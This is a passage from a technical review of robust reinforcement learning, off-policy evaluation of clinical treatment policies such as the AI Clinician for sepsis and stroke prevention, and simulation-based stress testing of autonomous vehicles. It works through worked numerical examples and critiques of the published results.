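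Leaving out unseen outcomes simplifies the theory but narrows the guarantee. If the simulator has no skids, a policy trained on a KL or $\chi^2$ set has no protection against them, whereas training with a total-variation set at least treats them as crashes.

Later work extends these methods to problems with too many states to list individually. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) prove regret bounds for general families of value functions, which can include neural networks. They assume that the real dynamics lead only to states that the training dynamics can also reach, and note that without this assumption, learning could take exponentially many samples.

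Lu and colleagues' revision of July 2026 adds a two-player version, in which an opponent can change its behaviour between episodes. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) covers problems with both several agents and large state spaces, but still needs a special condition to handle unseen states in total-variation sets. The theory now covers larger problems, but none of these results provides a method for acting in a state the learner has never encountered.

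The experiments in this line of work are small. He and colleagues tested their algorithm on an invented problem with five states and on the frozen lake game mentioned earlier. On the five-state problem, all the robust policies beat the ordinary one once the change in the environment exceeded 0.6 on the test's scale. On the frozen lake game, they did better in most cases.

### Choosing the radius

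A common complaint is that the radius is arbitrary. It need not be when the uncertainty comes from limited data, since Grand-Clément suggests adjusting it to the number of times each transition appears in the records. If an action has $m$ possible outcomes and $n$ independent records, a standard inequality gives a radius that contains the true probabilities with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((2^m-2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

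With three outcomes and 95% confidence, the radius is about $1.55/\sqrt n$ for $n$ patients. The radius of 0.15 for treatment A would correspond to about 106 patients, and the radius of 0.02 for treatment B to about 6,000.

This radius covers only the error from having few records. It shrinks to zero as the source hospital collects more records, even if the target hospital's patients respond differently. In the earlier insulin example, 4 units caused hypoglycaemia in one patient in ten at the first hospital and three in ten at the second, a distance of 0.2. Estimating that distance requires records from the target hospital or clinical judgement.

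Even with the right radius, the policy can choose the wrong dose. With $\rho=0.2$ for both doses, the adversary makes 2 units cause hypoglycaemia in one patient in five, though that dose never caused it at either hospital. The worst-case value falls to −0.62 for 2 units and −0.52 for 4 units, so the policy still chooses 4. If the developer rules out clinically impossible outcomes, the value of 2 units stays at −0.47 and the policy switches to that better dose. But the developer needs a medical or physical reason to rule out an outcome, because by the rule of three, 300 records without a case are still consistent with a rate of up to 1%.

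*Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (Li, Toumazis and Xiang, 2026) uses this kind of restriction. Its model determines each year whether a heavy smoker should have a scan, when it is uncertain whether cancer is present. The adversary can change how fast the disease progresses but cannot create transitions that the medical model rules out, such as a jump from no cancer to advanced cancer within a year.

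The study tried 14 radii, equivalent to total variation distances from 0.05 to 0.95, and tested each policy on 300 randomly altered versions of the disease model at each of seven levels of alteration. It scored policies by average quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The robust policies generally did better than a policy optimised for the original model alone, and a moderate radius did best.

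A developer can therefore tune the radius by testing instead of deriving it. But the test models were all variations on the model used in training, so the best radius for real patients could be quite different.

The robust policy recommended more scans and reduced lung cancer deaths in every setting for women and most settings for men. Planning for fast-growing cancers also led to more false positives and unnecessary follow-up tests, so a policy that guards against one harm can increase another.

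### When every step goes wrong

With a rectangular set, the adversary can use its full radius at every step, so even small radii quickly add up to a worst case that isn't plausible for any hospital or road. At $\rho=0.1$ an hour, the adversary can give a patient a 92% chance of dying within 24 hours ($1-0.9^{24}$), even if nobody dies in training. With a radius of only 0.001, a car that makes ten decisions a second would be almost certain to crash within ten minutes.

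A developer can partly address this by choosing a radius for the whole episode and converting it to a radius for each step. To limit the added risk to 10% over 24 decisions, the developer would set $\rho$ to about 0.0044 at each step. But by the formula for limited data, a radius that small would require about 124,000 records for every state and action. With the 6,000 records used to set treatment B's radius of 0.02, the added risk over the day could still reach 38%.

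That figure is too pessimistic because it assumes every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction at once. A joint confidence region, which is a set built from all the estimates together, makes such a coincidence much less plausible. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes these regions as statistically natural, but notes that they are not rectangular and that Bellman-style equations typically fail for them.

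Several compromises give the adversary less freedom. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a set with one fixed budget for changes across the whole model, so a large change in one place leaves less for others. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* describes weaker forms of rectangularity that still let programs solve the problem efficiently. In one, the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action.

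Grand-Clément also covers the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many states can depart from their estimated dynamics. If the adversary could use its radius of 0.1 at only two of the 24 decisions, the added risk of death would be 19% instead of 92%, but the limit of two would still need justification.

A developer can also restrain the policy. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, and mention healthcare and driving as settings where it is wise to stay near an established baseline. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to:

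$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\,\eta\,Q(s,a)}$$

In this formula, $\eta$ sets how far the policy may depart from the reference. Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, and the worst-case values are 0.74 for A and 0.84 for B. The policy gives B to 23% of patients when $\eta$ is 10 and to 94% when $\eta$ is 50. Keeping the policy close to the reference prevents a badly chosen radius from overturning established practice all at once. Gu and colleagues tested the method only on a small simulated problem.

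### Worst case or average case

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library with 17 robust learning algorithms, separates methods that change the learning objective from those that change the training data. Training for the worst case changes the objective, whereas domain randomisation changes the data and usually keeps the ordinary objective of maximising the average return across the simulators.

Average-case and worst-case training can produce different policies even when they use the same range of environments. In the earlier merging example, a patient merge is worth 0.8, while cutting in is worth 1 if the other driver brakes and −10 if not. Suppose the developer knows only that between 97% and 100% of drivers brake. Cutting in is worth 0.835 when averaged evenly over that range, so average-case training produces a policy that cuts in. It is worth only 0.67 if 97% of drivers brake, so worst-case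 training produces a policy that merges patiently.

If every driver brakes, the patient policy gives up 0.2 on each merge. If 97% do, the average-case policy gives up 0.13 and crashes on 3% of its merges. The average-case choice is better if the developer has good reason to think all rates in the range are equally likely. The worst-case choice requires knowing only the ends of the range, so it is more suitable when nobody knows how likely each environment is and a failure would be irreversible.

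The developer has not measured how often drivers brake, and both rules are substitutes for that measurement. Cutting in is the better choice if more than about 98.2% of drivers brake, so a good estimate of that rate would be enough to decide whether to cut in. Such measurements are most useful in states where the two policies choose different actions, which the developer can find by comparing the policies.

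## Estimating an untried policy's results from past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using data that a different policy produced. It helps a developer decide which of several trained policies, if any, deserves a trial, and a hospital can use it to compare dosing policies before any patient is treated with them. It works best when the new policy stays close to what clinicians already do, because nearly all of the data can become unusable when it doesn't.

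### Reweighting the patients who happened to match

Importance sampling gives a recorded patient more weight if the new policy would have been likely to treat that patient as the clinicians did. For $N$ patients with returns $G_i$, the estimate is:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is right on average if the developer knows the clinicians' action probabilities $\pi_\beta$, the clinicians sometimes took each action the new policy would take, and the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

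Suppose clinicians gave a drug with probability 0.2 to each of 20 patients with identical records, and the new policy would give it to all of them. By chance, six patients received it, and five of them survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient has a weight of 0. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the new policy's estimated survival rate is 5 × 5/20 = 1.25, or 125%.

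Weighted importance sampling (WIS) avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives 25/30, or 83%, the survival rate among the six treated patients. The weighted estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of records grows.

A per-decision version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, which helps when rewards come often. GLUCOSE's recommendation exactly matched the clinicians' dose in 27% of cases. If matches were independent, 2% of records would match for three hours in a row, but only one in 44 trillion would match for all 24 hours. The per-decision version helps much less when the only reward is survival, which comes after the last decision. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which evaluates a sepsis policy this way, also caps the ratio for each decision at 10. Capping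 makes an estimate steadier but adds bias, since an action with a true ratio of 20 counts half as much as it should.

### How quickly the records run out

If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, importance sampling keeps only the patients whose clinicians chose the policy's action at every decision. With one decision every four hours, three days of care involve 18 decisions. If clinicians agree with the policy 50% of the time, independently at each decision, one record in $2^{18}$ = 262,144 matches throughout, so a dataset of 17,000 patients would probably contain none. At 80% agreement, $0.8^{18}$ = 1.8% of records match, or about 306 of the 17,000.

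Matching records run out even faster in driving. At ten decisions a second, a policy that agrees with the human driver 99% of the time would match only 0.24% of one-minute recordings in full.

Far more of the data can be used if the new policy varies its choices. Suppose clinicians divide evenly between two treatments, and the new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. The ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 2 and 0, and after 18 decisions the data are still about as informative as records from half the original number of patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues recommend evaluating policies of this kind in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). However, the resulting estimate is for the 60% policy, not for one that always gives the first treatment.

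The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give a similarly precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 3.9.

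Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure on sepsis records from one Boston hospital, counting the patients with nonzero weight. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate for their learned policy. With 25 patients and an estimated survival rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 percentage points either way. Even for a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

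Developers should report the effective sample size beside every estimate. They should also report the number of patients with nonzero weight, how these patients differ from the rest, and the largest share of the total weight held by any one patient. For Gottesman and colleagues' policy, the 25 patients with nonzero weight had stayed 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. The estimate therefore described patients with short stays, however precise it was.

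Confidence intervals can hide the same problem. Developers often calculate them with the bootstrap, which redraws patients at random from the dataset and recalculates the estimate each time. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 10,000 redraws for a WIS comparison on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Redrawing adds no new patients to the data. If only five patients have any weight and all five survived, every redraw that includes any of them gives an estimated survival rate of 100%, so the interval has no width.

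### Estimating through a model of the policy's value

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses every record, whether or not the treatment matched. It learns the new policy's Q-function by repeating a regression:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The target is the same as Q-learning's, except that it uses the value of the action the policy would take next instead of the highest value available. If the reward is −0.1, the discount factor is 0.67, and the policy's next dose is worth 0.3 while another is worth 0.5, the target is −0.1 + 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.10. Once the values settle, the developer averages them over the patients' starting states.

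FQE does not need the clinicians' probabilities, but it assumes that the model can represent the true Q-function. It also needs records of the actions the policy would take. Without them, the regression has to extrapolate, which leads to the errors described earlier.

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model like this one and corrects it with importance weights. Working backwards from the last decision, it calculates for each patient:

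$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all patients. In the example with 20 patients, suppose the model predicts 70% survival with the drug. The outcome is 0.3 above the prediction for each of the five survivors and 0.7 below it for the one death. The estimate is 0.70 + 5 × (5 × 0.3 − 0.7)/20 = 0.90, or 90%. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right, but it can be badly wrong if both are wrong. It can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. For example, a model prediction of 40% would give an estimate of 105%. A weighted version, which divides the correction by the sum of the weights, gives 83% whether the model predicts 70% or 40%.

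None of these estimators can detect hidden confounding, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a doubly robust gain of 0.214 over clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300, and the FQE estimate agreed. This agreement makes it less likely that a badly fitted model explains the gain, but both estimates came from the same records and would share any error in them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a policy can score well under FQE even if it has learned to withdraw blood-pressure drugs by copying the treatment of patients in comfort care.

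### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known result from these methods is in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which trained a policy on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The developers built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling (WIS).

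Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended. They concluded that the policy's treatments were on average reliably better than the clinicians', and called for prospective trials.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had published their warning about such methods a few months earlier. In their tests, unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted per-decision estimate made never giving either treatment look like the best policy. The patients whose care matched that policy throughout were those well enough to need neither treatment, so the estimate compared healthy patients with everyone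 else.

They also plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. The plot was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched, but policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced the same shape. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so mortality rises with the gap for any policy that mostly recommends small doses. Low mortality among matched patients is therefore weak evidence for the AI Clinician.

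Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs beat the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling leaves out difficult cases, because a patient's death doesn't count against a policy that would have treated the patient differently from the clinicians. Their re-creation of the method scored well overall, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

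In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the re-creation used a different model and only patients who had received both treatments, and that a single patient proves little. They accepted that the no-drug estimate rests on the healthiest patients, but said that the AI Clinician does not share this bias because it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. They called the work a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

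The reply responds fairly to the re-creation but does not answer the main objection. If a policy always takes an action that 5% of clinicians chose, each match multiplies the patient's weight by 20, and five in a row multiply it by 3.2 million. A handful of patients could then determine the estimate. The AI Clinician clearly differs from a no-drug policy, but the patients whose treatment matched its choices could still have been unusual in some other way.

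### Rankings that depend on the method

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the same kind of sepsis data to test how much results depend on these choices. One set of evaluations used a reward that penalised a high early-warning score at each step and death at the end. Higher policy scores are better, and the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
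|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Supervised imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random treatment scored higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling (WIS). Giving every patient the maximum dose ranked seventh of eight policies under WIS but second under the doubly robust estimate. Under the doubly robust estimate, every policy, even giving no drugs, scored far above the clinicians' recorded average, so a developer cannot take those scores as literal predictions.

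The deep Q-network ranked first on both measures, but it almost never agreed with the clinicians. Its agreement score was 0.06 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for conservative Q-learning. The records therefore held very little direct evidence about the top-ranked policy. Batch-constrained Q-learning and the no-drug policy had the same WIS score, probably because both estimates were based on mostly the same few patients.

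Results also depend on how researchers define the reward and group patients into states. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, policies trained with seven different rewards had estimated mortality rates from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The policies from the later groupings agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatments.

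Recent studies have the same difficulty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports a small gain under all three of its estimators, but the estimated value of the clinicians' policy was 8.60 under weighted importance sampling (WIS) and 17.76 under fitted Q evaluation (FQE). The records show the clinicians' average return directly, so a developer can compare each estimate with it and distrust any that is far off.

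Two estimators can also lead to different decisions. *Learning from the Unseen* compared always giving intravenous treatment for sepsis with never giving it, using an organ-failure score on which lower is better. One existing estimator gave 66.3 for always treating and 67.2 for never treating, with overlapping intervals. Another, which allows for errors in the recorded treatments, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with a clear gap between the intervals.

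### A gain that disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a case in which a policy's gain passed several standard checks. The policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing another stroke, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The data covered 44,894 patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

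Importance sampling was unusable. One patient's weight reached $9.8\times10^{14}$, and the effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied on FQE and tried several versions of the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
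| Disability compared with the level predicted at admission | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and deterioration both compared with predictions | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

The second result had a p-value of 0.0002. It also passed a sensitivity test called the E-value. By a rough calculation, an unrecorded factor would need an 18-fold association with both treatment and outcome to explain the gain. Yet most of the gain disappeared when Rhee subtracted the outcome that a model predicted based on each patient's condition at admission. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167, so even the largest gain in the table was only 6% of a point.

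Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". The disability score partly reflects how ill patients were when they arrived, and in the evaluation this can look like an effect of treatment. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers both policies' averages equally, so it doesn't change the true gap between them. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.59 and the average prediction is 0.55, the adjusted averages are 0.05 and 0.04, and the gap is still 0.01. The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that the fitted Q-function had not separated severity from treatment. However, the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, which could have changed the true gap.

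Under either explanation, the original gain was unreliable. With the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the supposed gain. A direct analysis found no significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes. When Rhee used disability after one year, the same adjustment reduced the gain from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

The study does not rule out a benefit from reinforcement learning for stroke patients. About 98% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so the data held little sequential information to learn from, and care at these hospitals already followed guidelines closely. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. The p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they came from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of patients.

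From this experience Rhee drew up six checks:

1. Report FQE. Do not rely on the Q-values from training alone if they are at least twice as large. In about 450 runs, they were 5 to 131 times as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the dataset.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gain.
4. Subtract the outcome predicted at admission from the reward and estimate the gain again.
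5. Check the result with causal methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Find out whether the result holds across subgroups and hospitals.

Rhee found that three highly cited papers, including the original AI Clinician study, reported neither fitted Q evaluation (FQE) nor an effective sample size. The list comes from one registry and needs testing on others. The 10% threshold also needs an absolute minimum, because 10% of 200 patients is only 20.

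### Large gains and simple baselines

A large estimated gain is a reason to check for errors. In a study by Gottesman and colleagues, the clinicians' policy had a value of about 30, while a model-based estimate put the learned policy at 50 or more. Given the study's discount factor and average length of stay, a value of 50 would mean that no patients died. A value of 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

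Ignoring discounting, the AI Clinician study's values of 56.9 and 84.5 correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%. A reduction of that size from changing the doses of two existing treatments would be extraordinary, especially since Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Keeping the best of 500 versions also favours overestimates, just as choosing the highest-valued treatment does.

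Baselines help show whether a high estimate reflects a good policy or a faulty estimator. The estimator should first reproduce the clinicians' recorded result. It should then rank random treatment, no treatment and maximum doses below the clinicians wherever doctors are confident that those policies are harmful. If one of these harmful policies ranks above the clinicians, the developer has to fix the evaluation before considering the learned policy.

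The learned policy then has to beat the clinicians and simple alternatives, such as a supervised model that copies clinicians, a policy that always takes the most common action in each state, and a plain rule like giving fluid when an organ-failure score reaches 3. If a plain rule does as well, a hospital has little reason to accept a policy that is harder to check.

### Estimates as a filter and a guide to trials

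Gottesman and colleagues want researchers to keep using hospital records, which they call "a gold mine of information". They argue that ignoring data that could improve care would be unethical, and that current methods are well suited to suggesting small changes to existing practice. Komorowski and colleagues defend the AI Clinician as a way to narrow a wide range of treatments to a more rational set of choices.

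Rejecting a policy takes less precision than approving one. If clinicians achieve 80% survival and a candidate policy's estimate is 50%, an effective sample of 25 patients gives an interval of about 30% to 70%. That is enough to reject the candidate unless confounding explains the gap. FQE seems better at ranking policies than at predicting their exact results. Rhee cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which FQE's rankings had a correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for Q-values taken directly from training. A filter that shares the records' errors can still pass a harmful policy, as the no-drug result shows.

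Estimates can also help researchers decide whom to enrol in a trial. Rhee found a larger apparent treatment effect in patients with severe strokes and proposed it as a hypothesis for a trial, not as a reason to change treatment. By the formula used earlier, a trial needs about 7,100 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 30% to 27%. If records suggest that mortality would fall from 30% to 24% in a subgroup, a trial in that subgroup needs only about 1,700. But if mortality there actually falls only to 27%, the smaller trial has just a 28% chance of detecting the change, so researchers should plan for a smaller benefit than the records suggest.

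## Searching for rare crashes in simulation before release

Few driving records match what a new policy would do, so developers can estimate its crash rate in a simulator instead. But serious failures are rare even in simulation, and the estimate is only as reliable as the simulator.

### Why matching a recorded path is a poor test

In an open-loop test, the policy receives sensor data from a recorded drive and plans a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. The car never follows the plan, and each new plan starts from the recorded position, so small errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next. If a policy drifts 10 centimetres to the left every half-second, its open-loop error stays at 10 centimetres. A car that followed those plans could be 2 metres off its line after ten seconds.

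In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the simulated car. Other road users either repeat their recorded movements (log replay) or respond to the car (reactive traffic).

Suppose a recorded driver lets a faster car pass before changing lanes, but the policy changes lanes at once. The car behind is travelling 5 metres per second faster, and in the reactive test its driver starts to brake after one second.

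| Test | Car behind is 20 metres away | Car behind is 8 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | plan is one lane off the recording | plan is one lane off the recording |
| Log replay | crash after 4 seconds | crash after 1.6 seconds |
| Reactive | gentle braking (0.8 m/s²) avoids a crash | only hard braking (4.2 m/s²) avoids a crash |

Only the reactive test distinguishes a reasonable lane change from a dangerous one, but its result depends on the simulated driver. If that driver took two seconds to react, the second lane change would end in a crash.

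*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models in 656 pairs of simulated drives, with log replay in one drive of each pair and reactive traffic in the other. With reactive traffic, crashes that were not the model's fault fell from 195 to 9. Almost all of these had been rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle drove into a car that had left its recorded path. Crashes that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. The four models ranked in the same order both ways, so log replay may still be good enough for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they crash.

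### How well open-loop scores predict driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from open-loop tests and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Across seven models, path error was too weakly correlated with driving score to be a useful guide. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in its table give about −0.14. The model with the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score.

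NAVSIM's score, which also accounts for collisions and progress, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight models. But the model with the best collision score came third on NAVSIM and only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately from the main score.

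Other comparisons are less encouraging. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests, perhaps because the recorded traffic could not react. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested models that combine vision and language, and found rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.66. Open-loop tests are quick enough to run after every training change, but a developer should not approve a policy based on them.

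### Counting rare crashes by making them common

In a simulator, importance sampling can make dangerous situations more frequent and then correct for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ encounters is:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Unlike in off-policy evaluation, the developer can choose $q$.

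Suppose a car cuts in from a blind spot in one encounter in a million, and the developer raises this to one in a hundred in simulation. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 simulated encounters there are about 100 cut-ins. If 20 of them end in a crash, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0001/10,000, or one crash in 5 million encounters. Without the extra cut-ins, the developer would need about 100 million encounters to see 20 such crashes.

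The other 9,900 encounters each have a weight of about 1.01, so a single crash among them would multiply the estimate by about 500. Even with no crashes among them, the crash rate in ordinary encounters could be as high as one in 3,300 by the rule of three. Importance sampling therefore saves effort only for dangers the developer has already identified, and ordinary driving needs a much longer test of its own. Ordinary situations cause many failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or prior dangerous behaviour.

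Liu and colleagues change one simulated vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible, because changing every driver would make the weights as erratic as those for long treatment records. They score each nearby vehicle by multiplying the probability of a manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. A car alongside with a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and a 50% chance of causing a crash if it does, scores 0.00005. A car ahead with a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, and a 1% chance of causing a crash if it does, scores 0.00001. The simulator therefore makes the car alongside more likely to cut in. The crash chances come from a model of human drivers, so the method may rarely test manoeuvres that people handle easily but the policy does not.

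### Learned adversaries and their successors

In 2023 Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles that challenge the car being tested. They trained these vehicles only on dangerous moments, to address the curse of rarity described earlier. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this made testing thousands of times faster and could cut the miles required by 99.99%. The researchers also drove real cars among virtual traffic on an urban and a motorway test track in Michigan.

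Later work from the same group tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles from around 3,500 laps of a simulated town, about 1,000 times the human rate. Most of the apparent improvement relative to human drivers arises because the second study used a human crash rate 61% higher than the first did.

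In the 2026 tests, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around another car in one roundabout and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to slow down for drivers who ignored its right of way. The researchers then ran the software in a real car on a test track with virtual traffic and again saw various crashes.

These results are weaker evidence about a car that is nearly ready for release. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so an ordinary simulation would have produced about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many, and the study does not show how precise the method would be for such a car. Autoware also received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the tests could not reveal failures to detect them.

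### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a policy fail, without estimating how often it fails. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

The actions $a$ are those of the environment, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors, and $E$ is the set of failures. A reinforcement learning agent can do the search, with the policy under test as part of its environment. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

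Suppose the car hits a pedestrian if three sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or if the pedestrian suddenly sprints, with a probability of 0.0001. The errors have a joint probability of 0.001, so the search returns them first. The developer can learn from this what to fix, but not the crash rate. Fifty different sprints with a probability of 0.0001 each would together cause more crashes than the sensor errors.

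Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to return crashes no driver could avoid, and the same kind of crash repeatedly. Building knowledge of driving into the search produced a wider range of failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to check whether an update has introduced new faults.

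### Waymo's Critic and NVIDIA's AlpaSim

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three connected systems, called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Critic is a set of models that review driving and flag anything unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only if it also passes a separate safety review. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

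Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model, so an error in that model could affect all three. The Driver could handle a situation badly, the Simulator could show it wrongly, and the Critic, which Waymo presents as protection against a Driver "grading its own homework", could approve the result. Waymo also uses human judgement and closed-course tests, which should catch some shared errors, but it does not say how often they do.

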